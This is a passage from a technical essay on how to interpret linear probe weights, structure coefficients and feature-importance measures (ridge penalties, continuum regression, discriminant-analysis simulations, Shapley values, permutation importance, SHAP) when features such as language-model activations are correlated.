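| 0 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.06 | below 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.03 | below 0.01% |

A penalty of 20 makes the weights about four times as stable and shrinks them by less than a tenth. Any comparison between correlations and unpenalized weights therefore somewhat understates the stability of the penalized weights people actually use.

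The penalty doesn't help with the order, however. With two features, it changes the identity to

r₁ − r₂ = (1 + λ/n − r₁₂)(w₁ − w₂)

so the ranking is still the same as that of the correlations. If the true weights are 0.4 and 0.2, a penalty of 20 moves their averages to 0.29 and 0.25. The difference and its standard error both shrink to a fifth, and the larger feature still comes first in only 65% of samples.

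The activation pattern multiplies each component's weight by the component's variance:

pattern = Cov(z, y) × Var(z) / (Var(z) + λ/n)

The first factor is the plain covariance with the target. The second shrinks low-variance components and leaves high-variance ones nearly unchanged. It is 0.91 for a component whose variance is ten times λ/n, 0.5 for one whose variance equals λ/n, and 0.09 for one whose variance is a tenth of λ/n. The pattern of a ridge probe is therefore a smoothed version of the plain covariances. Differences between near-duplicate features lie along low-variance components, so smoothing makes their pattern entries more alike than their covariances with the target.

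As λ grows, λ/n becomes much larger than every variance, and each weight is close to Cov(z, y) × n/λ. All the weights shrink toward zero, but their direction approaches that of the covariances, which for two classes is the direction of the class-mean difference. Emneby and colleagues note that a high-variance component gets no weight if it has no covariance with the target, so a large λ does not simply favour the components that vary most.

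At this extreme, the weights point in the same direction as the unpenalized probe's pattern. The penalized probe's pattern multiplies each component's covariance with the target by that component's variance, so it leans toward the highest-variance components that have any covariance with the target. This pattern can be quite far from the class-mean difference, so anyone who wants that difference should compute it directly.

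Covariances also have sampling noise, but it is largest in different directions from the noise in least-squares weights. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to 8,000 activations from the language model Llama-2-7B, where the top principal component has a variance of 25,570. For a target with variance 1, chance alone gives this component a covariance of about 1.8 with the target, compared with 0.011 for a component with variance 1. The noise in the least-squares weights is about 0.00007 on the top component and 0.011 on the other. The class-mean difference in raw units therefore has most of its noise in the few directions with the highest variance, while the weights have most of theirs in the many low-variance directions.

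Dividing by a small variance also magnifies real covariances. A component with a variance of 0.0001 and a true covariance of 0.001 with the target gets a weight of 10, and more data makes that weight more stable across samples but not smaller. Emneby and colleagues found large weights on low-variance directions even in a small transformer for which they had listed every possible input up to a certain length, so there was no sampling error.

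### Continuum regression

Increasing the ridge penalty gradually moves the weights from the least-squares solution to the covariances. Stone and Brooks (1990), in *Continuum Regression*, arrived at a similar family of directions while studying prediction from many more variables than observations. For example, chemists estimate the protein in flour from 25 samples and up to 700 measurements of reflected light. Stone and Brooks showed that three of the existing methods for such problems differ only in what they maximize.

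Each method looks for a direction of unit length. Let t be the projection of the examples onto it. Continuum regression chooses the direction that maximizes

corr(t, y)² × Var(t)^γ

where γ (gamma) is a number from zero upwards that sets how much variance counts.

- With γ = 0, only the correlation matters, and the result is the direction of the least-squares weights.
- With γ = 1, the expression is proportional to the squared covariance between t and y. This is the criterion of partial least squares, a method popular in chemistry, and the result is the direction of the features' covariances with the target.
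- As γ grows without limit, only variance matters, and the result is the first principal component, which ignores the target.

Fel and colleagues apply this family to linear probes. For two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, they write Δ for the class-mean difference and v for a direction of unit length. The gap between the projected class means is then v·Δ, and

corr(t, y)² × Var(t) = (v·Δ)² / 4

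The right-hand side is largest when v points along Δ, so the class-mean difference is the solution for γ = 1. A direction can correlate very strongly with the label despite a tiny gap between the class means, if the activations vary even less within each class. Least squares does not penalize such a direction, while the class-mean difference weights correlation and variance equally.

If the features are standardized, the direction at γ = 1 is the vector of their correlations with the target, which in least squares is proportional to the structure coefficients. So the two readings in dispute since the 1970s lie on one scale, at γ = 0 and γ = 1.

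The link to ridge regression is exact. For γ between 0 and 1, the direction that continuum regression chooses is that of the ridge weights with

λ/n = γ × Var(t) / (1 − γ)

where Var(t) is the variance along the chosen direction. At γ = 0.5, for example, λ/n equals that variance, and as γ approaches 1 the penalty grows without limit. Going beyond the covariances toward the first principal component would take a negative penalty. Sundberg reports a more general result that he proved with Björkström. Any criterion that rewards both higher correlation and higher variance leads to a direction of the ridge type, whatever its exact form.

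Penalizing a probe therefore moves its weights part of the way toward correlations. How far depends on λ, so two studies that both interpret "probe weights" may be at quite different points between unpenalized weights and correlations. Cross-validation typically chooses λ for accuracy on held-out examples, and that value isn't necessarily good for interpretation.

Any choice other than γ = 0 depends on the units of the features. Rescaling a feature in least squares changes its weight but not the score, whereas with a penalty it changes both. Stone and Brooks normally standardized every feature. Sundberg warns that this can amplify noise in uninformative features, and suggests that the choice of scaling tends to matter more than the choice of method. That seems plausible for activations in which a few dimensions have very large values.

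### Do structure coefficients only repeat univariate tests?

According to *On Statistical Significance of Discriminant Function Coefficients* (Sajobi, Fick and Lix, 2020), Bargmann showed in 1970 that structure coefficients are equivalent to the F statistics from testing each variable on its own. This equivalence protects them from collinearity, but it is also the basis of Rencher's objection to them. Rencher made the same objection to their use in canonical correlation analysis in *On the Use of Correlations to Interpret Canonical Functions* (1988).

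For two classes, the proof takes two lines. Let dⱼ be the difference between the class means on feature j, and SDⱼ its standard deviation within classes. D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart the class means are once the spread and correlations of all the features are taken into account. Then

within-group structure coefficient = dⱼ / (SDⱼ × D)
t statistic = dⱼ / (SDⱼ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

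The numerators are the same, and the denominators differ only by a factor that all features share. The F statistic for two groups is the square of t, so it ranks features in the same order as the absolute value of t. Everything the model has learned about how the features work together goes into D, a single number that cannot change the features' ranking.

The objection holds for an unpenalized least-squares probe or discriminant analysis. The structure coefficients are more stable than the weights because each is a separate comparison that the researcher could have made without a probe.

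Structure coefficients can still be useful, depending on what "importance" means. Sajobi and colleagues credit Huberty and Wisenbaker with separating three meanings: a variable's contribution to an underlying construct, to the discriminant score, or to the difference between the groups. Huberty and Wisenbaker proposed the standardized weight for the contribution to the score. Structure coefficients suit the first meaning, because a variable can be a good indicator of a construct even if three other variables measure it equally well. Huberty had also recommended an index of how much the distance between the groups falls when one variable is left out. In the two-feature example, a similar measure would score both features near zero, because either can replace the other.

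The equivalence also breaks down once the probe has a penalty. Imagine ten standardized features that correlate with each other at 0.9, and an eleventh that is independent of them. Each of the eleven correlates with the target at 0.3, so univariate tests can't tell them apart. A ridge probe with λ/n = 1 gives the following results:

| Reading | Each of the ten | The eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.30 | 0.30 |
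| Weight | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Activation pattern | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The penalty hardly affects the component that the ten features share, which has a variance of 9.1, but it halves the weight of the eleventh feature, which has a variance of 1. The pattern reflects that this probe's score follows the group more closely than it follows the eleventh feature. The weights suggest the opposite because the ten features split the group's weight.

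This lends some support to the argument by Gjølbye and colleagues that an explanation should use the model's output rather than the true label. The difference between using the output and using the label is clearest when a model has learned something odd. Suppose a probe puts all its weight on the first of two features that correlate at 0.95. The structure coefficients are then 1 and 0.95, whether or not either feature is related to the label. They correctly describe what the score varies with, even though the probe ignores the second feature.

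The reply therefore only partly succeeds. A penalized probe's pattern contains information about the probe, but that information comes from the penalty and changes with λ.

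## Simulation studies of discriminant and canonical analysis

The formulas for least squares cover a probe with a fixed target, such as a two-class label. They don't directly cover discriminant analysis with several groups, or canonical analysis, which fits a weighted sum on both sides, so statisticians studied these methods with Monte Carlo simulations. The researcher invents a population with known means and correlations, draws hundreds or thousands of random samples from it, and fits the same model to each. Because the researcher chose the true values, a simulation can show whether the coefficients are right on average, in addition to how much they differ between samples, which is all that real data can show.

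The simulation studies' conclusions range from no difference between weights and structure coefficients to a very large advantage for structure coefficients. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how collinear the simulated populations were and how researchers defined stability.

### Comparing values

Thompson simulated 64 situations for canonical analysis and drew 1,000 samples for each. The situations differed in the number of variables, the sample size, and the correlations within and between the two sets of variables. He presented the results at a conference in 1989 and published them in 1991. Sampling error affected function and structure coefficients about equally, except perhaps when some correlations within a set were quite large. He concluded that stability was not a good enough reason to prefer structure coefficients, and that the case for them has to rest on what they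 measure.

His exception is where variance inflation predicts a difference. For six features that all correlate equally with each other, the formula gives:

| Correlation between features | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of a weight, relative to uncorrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 9.1 |

Correlations of 0.3 or 0.5 reduce the precision of the weights only slightly, so a study with mostly moderate correlations will find little harm from collinearity, even though the formula is correct.

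Ramírez Santana, Hernández Cabrera and Hess Medler (2000) report the strongest result in favor of structure coefficients in *Comportamiento muestral de los coeficientes del análisis discriminante*. They simulated discriminant analyses with 3, 6 or 9 variables and three or six groups. The groups had 25 cases each, 100 cases each or unequal sizes. Variances were equal or unequal across groups, and the data were normal, skewed, sharply peaked or both skewed and peaked. Combining these factors gave 144 conditions, each with 200 samples. All correlations between variables were 0.70.

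With 25 cases per group, the standard deviation across samples was between 0.11 and 0.40 for the weights and between 0.001 and 0.07 for the structure coefficients. Bias, the absolute difference between the average estimate and the population value, was 0.10 to 0.33 for the weights and 0.05 to 0.14 for the structure coefficients. Ramírez Santana and colleagues added the squared bias to the squared standard deviation to get a total error, and recommended structure coefficients on that basis.

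They describe structure coefficients as better in every condition, but in their tables the structure coefficients vary more than the weights in 5 of the 48 conditions with 100 cases per group. Across those 48 conditions, the standard deviations range from 0.012 to 0.038 for weights and from 0.003 to 0.024 for structure coefficients.

The design also allows a check against theory. The groups were 3 units apart on every variable, so if the variables had a standard deviation of 1 within groups, the groups hardly overlapped. Nearly all the uncertainty in the weights then comes from the estimated covariances within groups, and for normal data

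standard deviation of a weight ≈ √(variance inflation factor / degrees of freedom)

where the degrees of freedom are the number of cases minus the number of groups. With correlations of 0.70, the inflation factor is 2.4 for three variables, 2.8 for six and 3.0 for nine. For normal data with equal variances, the comparison looks like this:

| Variables | Groups | Predicted, 25 per group | Reported, 25 per group | Predicted, 100 per group | Reported, 100 per group |
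|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.038 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.030 |

With 25 cases per group, the reported standard deviations are mostly close to the prediction. With 100, they are smaller than predicted by a factor of two to six. Quadrupling the number of cases should halve a standard deviation, but the reported ones fall by a factor of about 4 to 20 across all the distributions. Ramírez Santana and colleagues note the high stability at 100 cases but don't explain it.

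The results for structure coefficients are even harder to explain. In four of the six rows above, their standard deviation rises when the groups grow from 25 to 100 cases. With six groups and three variables, it rises from 0.0013 to 0.0039. The bias in that condition is 0.127 with 25 cases per group, about a hundred times the standard deviation, and almost disappears with 100. One possible cause, which nothing in the article confirms, is confusion between the total and within-group versions of the coefficient. In this population they are about 0.996 and 0.894, so comparing one with the other would give a bias of roughly the reported size.

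Theory supports the direction of the finding. For a within-group structure coefficient c, a similar approximation gives a standard deviation of c√((1 − c²) / degrees of freedom). With six variables and three groups of 25, this is about 0.05, a quarter of the 0.20 for the weights, but the study reports 0.009. Structure coefficients could plausibly be four times less variable than weights in this population, but probably not about eighty times, the largest difference reported.

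Even the fourfold advantage is partly an effect of scale. In the six-variable design, the true weights are about 0.19 and the true structure coefficients are 0.87. Structure coefficients are correlations, and estimates of a correlation that close to the upper limit of 1 have little room to vary.

### Ranking the variables

Researchers often care less about the exact coefficients than about which variables rank highest. Studies that scored rankings found much less difference between weights and correlations.

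Barcikowski and Stevens (1975), in *A Monte Carlo Study of the Stability of Canonical Correlations, Canonical Weights*, simulated repeated canonical analyses using eight data matrices from published work, with 7 to 41 variables. The canonical correlations, which measure how strongly the two weighted sums are related, were very stable. They found no solid evidence that structure coefficients were more reliable than weights for finding the most important variables. Both required 42 to 68 subjects per variable.

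Huberty's simulation of the same year, which used 90 to 450 cases in total, compared the coefficients in discriminant analysis by how consistently they ranked ten variables. Finch and Laking report that structure coefficients did slightly better with five groups and standardized weights slightly better with three. Schneider (2004), in *Comparison of the Usefulness of Within-Group and Total-Group Structure Coefficients*, adds that all the coefficients generally did poorly at ordering the variables correctly.

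This is roughly what the algebra predicts, since ranking features by signed weight or by signed correlation gives the same order when all the features correlate equally with each other.

A calculation shows why ranking takes so many cases. If two variables correlate with each other at 0.5, and with the target at 0.50 and 0.45, it takes about 780 cases to put them in the right order in 95% of samples. In a set of 12 variables, that is 65 cases per variable, and a full ranking requires all 66 pairs to be in the right order.

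Schneider therefore asked a coarser question, whether structure coefficients could distinguish three sizes of group difference. She simulated two groups that differed by 0, 0.5 or 1 standard deviation on each of two to four variables. The groups had 10, 50, 100 or 500 cases, and correlations between variables fell into five ranges from near 0 to near 1. She drew 5,000 samples for each combination and counted how often every coefficient fell within the range expected from samples of 1,000 per group.

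Collinearity often helped. With four variables that each differed by 0.5 standard deviations, the total structure coefficients all fell within their expected ranges in the following shares of samples:

| Cases per group | Correlations up to 0.20 | Correlations above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 60% |
| 100 | 20% | 88% |
| 500 | 78% | 99.9% |

Errors in highly correlated features move together. Schneider scaled each sample's coefficients so that their squares added up to 1, which removes this shared movement. With two variables, one of which didn't differ between the groups, collinearity made almost no difference. With 50 cases per group, about 50% of samples fit the pattern at every level of correlation. The main uncertainty here is the chance difference between the groups on the irrelevant variable, and the standard error of that difference doesn't depend on the other variable.

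These percentages cover only samples in which an overall test found a significant difference between the groups. With 10 cases per group, many samples fail that test, and those that pass tend to have exaggerated group differences. Excluding the samples that fail makes the structure coefficients more stable, because they are unstable when the score barely predicts the groups.

The study compared total structure coefficients with within-group structure coefficients rather than with weights. Schneider expected the within-group version to do better because the simulated populations had identical covariances within groups, but neither version was consistently better. The total version did better when all variables differed equally between the groups, and in many conditions the two differed by no more than about three percentage points.

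### What counts as the right order

Finch and Laking tested standardized weights similarly, with two groups, six variables, total samples of 30 to 150 and correlations up to 0.8. They compared neighboring variables in the list and counted how often the one with the larger difference between groups also had the larger weight.

In one set of conditions, the group difference was 3 standard deviations on the first variable and fell by 0.5 with each variable, to 0.5 on the sixth. With normal data and equal covariances, 65% to 70% of neighboring pairs were in the correct order with 30 cases, and 81% to 86% with 150. When one group had five times the variance of the other and the correlations were 0.8, the share fell to 20% to 24%.

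But weights do not estimate the benchmark order. With two groups, the size of the group differences determines the order of the structure coefficients but not the order of the weights, even in the whole population. Suppose that all six variables correlate at 0.8, and that the first does not differ between the groups while the other five differ equally. The first variable is then a suppressor, and its weight is four times as large as any other, although the benchmark puts it last. A perfectly estimated weight can therefore fail such a test.

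Sampling error cannot explain another of their results. When only the first variable differed between the groups, by 0.8 standard deviations, the share of samples with the correct order fell from 33% with 30 cases to 24% with 150. At correlations of 0.8, it was 2%. In that population, the first weight is more than five times as large as each of the others and has the opposite sign, so more data should make it almost certain to rank first. The sign of a discriminant function is arbitrary, so the problem might come from comparing signed weights instead of absolute sizes.

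### Testing the 0.3 cut-off

Applying a cut-off requires only a decision about each variable, not a full ranking. In a later study, Schneider tested the rule that a structure coefficient of at least 0.3 is meaningful. She simulated two groups of 50 to 200 cases with two to five variables, and set the group difference on each variable to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations. Since every variable differed between the groups, the rule succeeded only if all the coefficients passed the cut-off.

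The rule generally worked for medium and large differences but was less reliable for small ones. With 50 cases per group and four variables that each differed by 0.5, all four total coefficients passed in 69% of samples when correlations were lowest and in 98% when they were highest. With five variables that each differed by 0.2 and low correlations, all five passed in only 29% of samples, even with 200 cases per group.

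The most interesting failures occurred with mixed effects and correlations above 0.8. For two medium differences and one large one, the within-group coefficients all passed in 65% of samples with 50 cases per group, but in under 1% of samples with 100 per group and 9% with 150. More cases would normally make the coefficients more stable. The population probably differed between these conditions, because Schneider drew the exact correlations at random within each range.

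Small changes in very high correlations can greatly change a within-group structure coefficient. This coefficient is the group difference on one variable, in standard deviations, divided by the distance D between the groups on all the variables together. For differences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, D is 0.99 when all the variables correlate at 0.90 and 1.83 when they correlate at 0.98. The coefficient of a variable with a medium difference (0.5) therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.27, which is below the cut-off. At a correlation of 0.98, with enough cases, every sample would give the same coefficient and the rule would fail every time.

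This also means that correlations among the features affect the absolute sizes of structure coefficients, through D, but not their order or relative sizes.

### Canonical analysis and later functions

Some of the disagreement comes from the type of model. In a two-class probe, a structure coefficient is the feature's correlation with a fixed label, divided by a number that all features share. In canonical analysis, the label's place is taken by another weighted sum. If t is the score of the other set and R is the canonical correlation, then

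structure coefficient of feature j = corr(xⱼ, t) / R

The weights that define the score t are also estimated, and their errors carry over into the structure coefficients. Collinearity in the other set of variables does little harm because it hardly affects the score, but a large set makes overfitting easier. This probably helps explain why two studies of canonical analysis, one by Barcikowski and Stevens and one by Thompson, found less of an advantage for structure coefficients than the theory of two-class probes suggests.

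Canonical analysis and discriminant analysis with several groups produce more than one function. Each new function separates the groups, or relates the two sets of variables, as well as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If two functions are about equally strong, the data determine the plane they span but not the two directions within it. A variable with structure coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 on two functions can have 0.71 and −0.57 in the next sample if the functions rotate by 45 degrees. The weights change in the same way, so interpreting correlations instead of weights doesn't remove this instability.

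Sa'ad (1980), in the dissertation *Stability of Canonical Weights*, studied populations whose first two canonical correlations were equal or very close, and measured the stability of the whole space that the functions span as well as of separate weights. Sa'ad also derived the variance of the first canonical weight for a population with one common factor and compared it with simulated results. Cariffe (1987), in *A Monte Carlo Study of the Robustness of Canonical Correlation*, found that the effect of the number of real functions in the population depended largely on whether one compared the variates (the weighted sums) or the loadings and canonical correlations.

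The population that Ramírez Santana and colleagues used avoids the problem because its group means lie on a straight line, so one function contains all the real differences between the groups. A two-class probe also has only one function. A probe that distinguishes ten languages has up to nine, and some of them may separate the languages almost equally well.

### How many cases per variable?

Several of these studies led to rules of thumb. The least demanding one comes from ecology, where researchers use discriminant analysis to find out, for example, which features of a habitat distinguish the places where a species lives. Williams and Titus (1988), in *Assessment of sampling stability in ecological applications of discriminant analysis*, ran 32,400 discriminant analyses, varying the number of variables, the spread of the data within groups, the arrangement of the group means and the sample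 size. They recommended that each group have at least three times as many cases as there are variables.

They also reviewed 142 analyses from 60 published studies. Sample sizes often met the rule, but group sizes were frequently very unequal, and most studies did not report whether they had checked the method's assumptions.

Three cases per variable is far fewer than the 42 to 68 that Barcikowski and Stevens asked for, but their goal of reliably identifying the most important variables was harder to meet. Williams and Titus wanted "reasonable levels of stability" in what they call loadings, a term that some researchers use for weights and others for structure coefficients.

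For weights, a simple case shows how different these standards are. Suppose p uncorrelated features with equal weights together explain half the variance of the target. With standardized features and target, each squared weight is 0.5/p and its sampling variance is about 0.5/(n − p), so

standard error / weight ≈ √(p / (n − p))

This ratio depends only on the number of cases per variable, which is why such rules can make sense at all.

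| Rule | Standard error relative to the weight | Total cases for 20 variables | Total cases for 4,096 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per variable in each of two groups | 0.45 | 120 | 24,576 |
| 42 per variable | 0.16 | 840 | 172,032 |
| 68 per variable | 0.12 | 1,360 | 278,528 |

At the lowest standard, a typical weight is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which is enough to be fairly sure of its sign but not to tell whether it is larger than a similar weight. At the highest standard, it is about eight standard errors from zero.

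Collinearity makes any fixed sample-size rule unreliable. If the noise and the weights stay the same but the variance inflation factor is 10, each ratio in the table grows by a factor of 3.2, and the weights need roughly ten times as many cases for the same precision. Williams and Titus themselves warn that the required sample size varies with each factor they studied, especially the total variation in the data.

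### From tens of variables to thousands

Among the studies that compared the two coefficients, Barcikowski and Stevens used the largest matrix, with 41 variables. The layers of a mid-sized language model have about 4,000 dimensions. Emneby and colleagues took 8,000 activations from Llama-2-7B, or about two per dimension, which is fewer than any of these rules require. At that ratio, the standard error of an unpenalized weight in the simple case above would be about as large as the weight itself.

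The simulated correlations were also much simpler than those in a network. If all features correlate equally at r, the variance inflation factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − r), however many features there are. This limit is 3.3 at r = 0.70, so adding thousands of variables to the design of Ramírez Santana and colleagues would hardly increase the collinearity. Activations have no such limit, since a dimension may correlate only weakly with each of the others and still be almost perfectly predictable from all of them together. Inflation can also vary greatly between dimensions, and then rankings by weight and by correlation may differ in stability.

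Most of these studies used normal data, but those that tried other distributions usually found less stable results. Ramírez Santana and colleagues found that, with six variables and three groups of 25, strong skew raised the standard deviation of the weights from 0.20 to 0.32 and that of the structure coefficients from 0.009 to 0.017. Cariffe found that sample solutions moved further from the population solution as the data became coarser and closer to binary. This could matter for neurons that are inactive on most inputs and active on a few.

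The simulations that compared weights with correlations used discriminant or canonical analysis without a ridge penalty, and drew independent cases. A ridge penalty would make the weights more stable. Sampling words from the same text would make both measures less stable than the same number of independent examples would.

A researcher could remove some of these differences with existing methods. Barcikowski and Stevens simulated from published data matrices instead of made-up correlations, and a researcher could similarly simulate from the covariance matrix of a model's activations. The researcher could then add labels with a known relationship to the activations, fit penalized probes, and compare both readings with their true values. Estimating the covariance matrix takes many more examples than dimensions, but the examples don't need labels, so a large collection of ordinary text would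 be enough.

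## Shapley values, relative weights and permutation importance when features are correlated

When features are correlated, least squares divides their shared information between them in a way that changes from sample to sample, while their correlations with the target count it more than once. In the earlier example of two features that correlate at 0.95, each feature alone explains 34% of the target's variance. That adds up to 68%, but the two together explain only 35%. Several methods divide that 35% between the features.

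### Averaging over every order of entry

Suppose we add features to a regression one at a time and record how much each raises R², the share of the variance that the model explains. The gain depends on which features came before:

| Order | Gain from feature 1 | Gain from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 0.342 | 0.009 |
| Feature 2 first | 0.009 | 0.342 |
| Average | 0.176 | 0.176 |

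These averages are called Shapley values, after a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. With more features, the average covers every order in which the features can be added. Psychologists call the same numbers general dominance weights. They are part of dominance analysis, which Budescu introduced in 1993. Dominance analysis also includes two stricter comparisons. One feature completely dominates another if it adds more to every model that contains neither. Conditional dominance requires only that its average gain be larger at each model size.

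With two features, the share has a simple formula:

share of feature 1 = R²/2 + (r₁² − r₂²)/2

Calculating the share doesn't involve dividing by a small number, as calculating the least-squares weights does when features are collinear. With 100 examples, the standard error is about 0.08 for R² and about 0.03 for r₁² − r₂², which gives a standard error of 0.04 for the share. The share of 0.176 is therefore more than four standard errors from zero, while the weight is 1.16 standard errors from zero. The share also can't have the wrong sign, because adding a feature never lowers R² in the sample.

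The two shares differ by r₁² − r₂², so they rank the features exactly as the absolute weights do, and no more reliably. If the true weights are 0.4 and 0.2, the true shares are 0.182 and 0.170, so the feature with twice the weight has a share only 7% larger. That feature ranks first in only 65% of samples by either measure.

Shapley shares also describe something other than the fitted model. In the earlier suppressor example, x₁ is signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise alone, and x₃ is the signal with a little noise of its own:

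| Reading | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Structure coefficient | 0.71 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shapley share of R² | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

More than half of the credit goes to x₃, which has no weight in the full model, because x₃ is very useful in models that lack x₁ or x₂. The suppressor gets 11% despite containing no signal. These shares are sensible measures of how much each feature would contribute across all possible regressions, but the probe is only one of those regressions.

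### Relative weights

The number of regressions is a practical problem. According to *Assessing the importance of predictors of adherence to a digital self‑management intervention*, k features have 2ᵏ − 1 submodels. Twenty features therefore require about a million regressions, and the 4,096 entries of an activation require far more than any computer could run.

Johnson's relative weights need only one set of calculations:

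1. Replace the standardized features with new variables z₁ to zₚ that are uncorrelated with each other and as close as possible to the originals.
2. Regress the standardized target on the new variables. Their squared coefficients b₁² to bₚ² add up to R².
3. Divide each squared coefficient among the original features according to their squared correlations with that new variable.

In symbols, with λⱼₖ for the correlation between feature j and new variable k,

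relative weight of feature j = λⱼ₁²b₁² + … + λⱼₚ²bₚ²

In the two-feature example, each feature correlates at 0.81 with its own new variable and at 0.59 with the other, so it gets 66% of its own variable's squared coefficient and 34% of the other's. The result always equals the Shapley share when there are two features, but the two methods can differ when there are more, though the adherence study describes their results as largely similar.

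### How often the order recurs

Azen and Budescu (2003) used the bootstrap to check dominance results. The usual summary is reproducibility, the share of bootstrap samples in which a pair of features has the same dominance relation as in the full sample.

*Comparing the Relative Importance of Predictors of Intention to Use Bicycles* tested complete dominance among six predictors across resamples. Most findings of complete dominance recurred reliably, but habits dominated attitude in every submodel in only 59.7% of resamples. The study scored each resample 1 if habits dominated, 0 if attitude did and 0.5 if neither did. The average score was 0.783, so neither predictor dominated in about 37% of resamples and attitude dominated in about 3%.

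High reproducibility can be weak evidence. For general dominance, if the bootstrap differences are normally distributed, a reproducibility of 84% means the difference between two features is only one standard error from zero, while a conventional 5% test requires about 97.5%. Azen (2000), in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons*, compared four ways of building confidence intervals for dominance on simulated normal and lognormal data. The method based on the probability that one predictor dominates another detected dominance too readily.

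Relative weights can't be negative, so even a useless feature has a positive relative weight in nearly every sample. Johnson's 2004 bootstrap standard errors could not show whether a relative weight differed significantly from zero. Tonidandel, LeBreton and Johnson proposed a bootstrap test for this in *Determining the Statistical Significance of Relative Weights* (2009) and used simulations to study its false positives, power and bias. A simple safeguard is to add a column of random numbers to the data and check whether a real feature's relative weight is reliably larger than the random column's.

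### Permutation importance

Permutation importance uses one fitted model. The researcher shuffles a feature's values across the examples, leaves the other features alone and measures how much the prediction error rises. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prove in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) that for a least-squares model, on the data it was fitted to, the average rise in squared error per example is

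2 × wⱼ² × Var(xⱼ)

Permutation importance is twice the squared standardized weight, so it ranks the features of a least-squares probe by the size of their standardized weights and is no more stable than those weights. Squaring also inflates the estimated importance on average, because positive and negative errors in the weights no longer cancel. In the two-feature example, the true importance is 0.18, but the average estimate from 100 examples is about 0.31.

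Shuffling also produces many examples of a kind that is rare in the data. The two features differ by more than 0.95 in only 0.3% of the original examples, but in about half after one of them is shuffled. For these examples, a linear probe's score depends heavily on the poorly determined difference between the two weights. A tree model or neural network saw few such examples in training, so its output there can be almost arbitrary. The rise in error then partly measures how the model behaves on inputs that rarely occur.

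A conditional version shuffles only the leftover part of a feature, the part that the other features can't predict. For least squares this gives

2 × wⱼ² × Var(xⱼ) × (1 − Rⱼ²)

In the example, the importance of each feature falls from 0.18 to 0.018. Another solution is to refit the model without the feature. The remaining feature then explains most of what the removed one did, so R² drops by only 0.009. Both methods correctly show that either feature is nearly dispensable, but they don't remove the sampling error. Each estimate is proportional to the squared ratio of the weight to its standard error, so if a feature is hard to tell from a useless one by its weight, it is just as hard to tell by its conditional importance.

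*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conditional measure and two other methods for avoiding such unrealistic examples. One of them uses knockoffs, artificial copies that preserve the correlations among the features but have no link of their own to the target. The paper reports that these methods reduce or eliminate the extrapolation. That makes the measurements more realistic, but whether they are also more stable has to be tested separately.

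### SHAP

Shapley regression refits the model for every subset of features and divides R² among the features. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley rule on a single fitted model to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Researchers usually summarize a feature's importance as its average absolute SHAP value over many examples.

The usual version fills in missing features with values from other examples, ignoring the correlations among features. For a linear probe's score, the result is simply

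SHAP value of feature j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

If a linear probe's features are normally distributed, each feature's average absolute SHAP value is 0.80 times its absolute standardized weight. SHAP values and standardized weights therefore rank the features in the same order, and collinearity makes both rankings equally unstable.

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* describes this problem in a logistic regression on 1,961 people. The cross-validated loss was almost flat over several orders of magnitude of penalty strength, so many models predicted about equally well but divided the credit among features differently. With a weak penalty, correlated body measurements tend to get large weights that offset each other. The researchers therefore explained the most strongly penalized model whose loss was within one standard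 error of the minimum. This choice is sensible, but it also moves the explanation toward each feature's separate correlation with the target, as the ridge results showed.

Conditional SHAP fills in missing features with what the known ones predict. Take the two standardized features again, with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The conditional SHAP value of the first feature is

w₁x₁ + 0.475(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

On a typical example the two features are nearly equal, so the first feature's SHAP value is close to (0.525w₁ + 0.475w₂)x₁. The coefficient of x₁ is almost the average of the two weights. The data determine that average well, so the standard error is 0.04 per unit of x₁ instead of 0.26. But the method gives credit to features that the probe doesn't use. If the weights are (1, 0), the second feature's SHAP value is 0.475x₂, and that feature receives about 46% of the total importance. Structure coefficients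 behave similarly. For the same probe, they are 1 and 0.95.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Many models involve randomness in training, so two models can give different explanations even when fitted to the same sample. Gradient boosting, for example, builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how, when features are correlated, the one chosen first can absorb much of the signal it shares with the others, which gives it an advantage in later trees. A different random seed can give that advantage to another feature.

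Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of collinear features can have three desirable properties at once. They define them as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
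- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof assumes that two of these models disagree about a pair of collinear features, with j ahead in one and k ahead in the other. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put k first, which is a contradiction.

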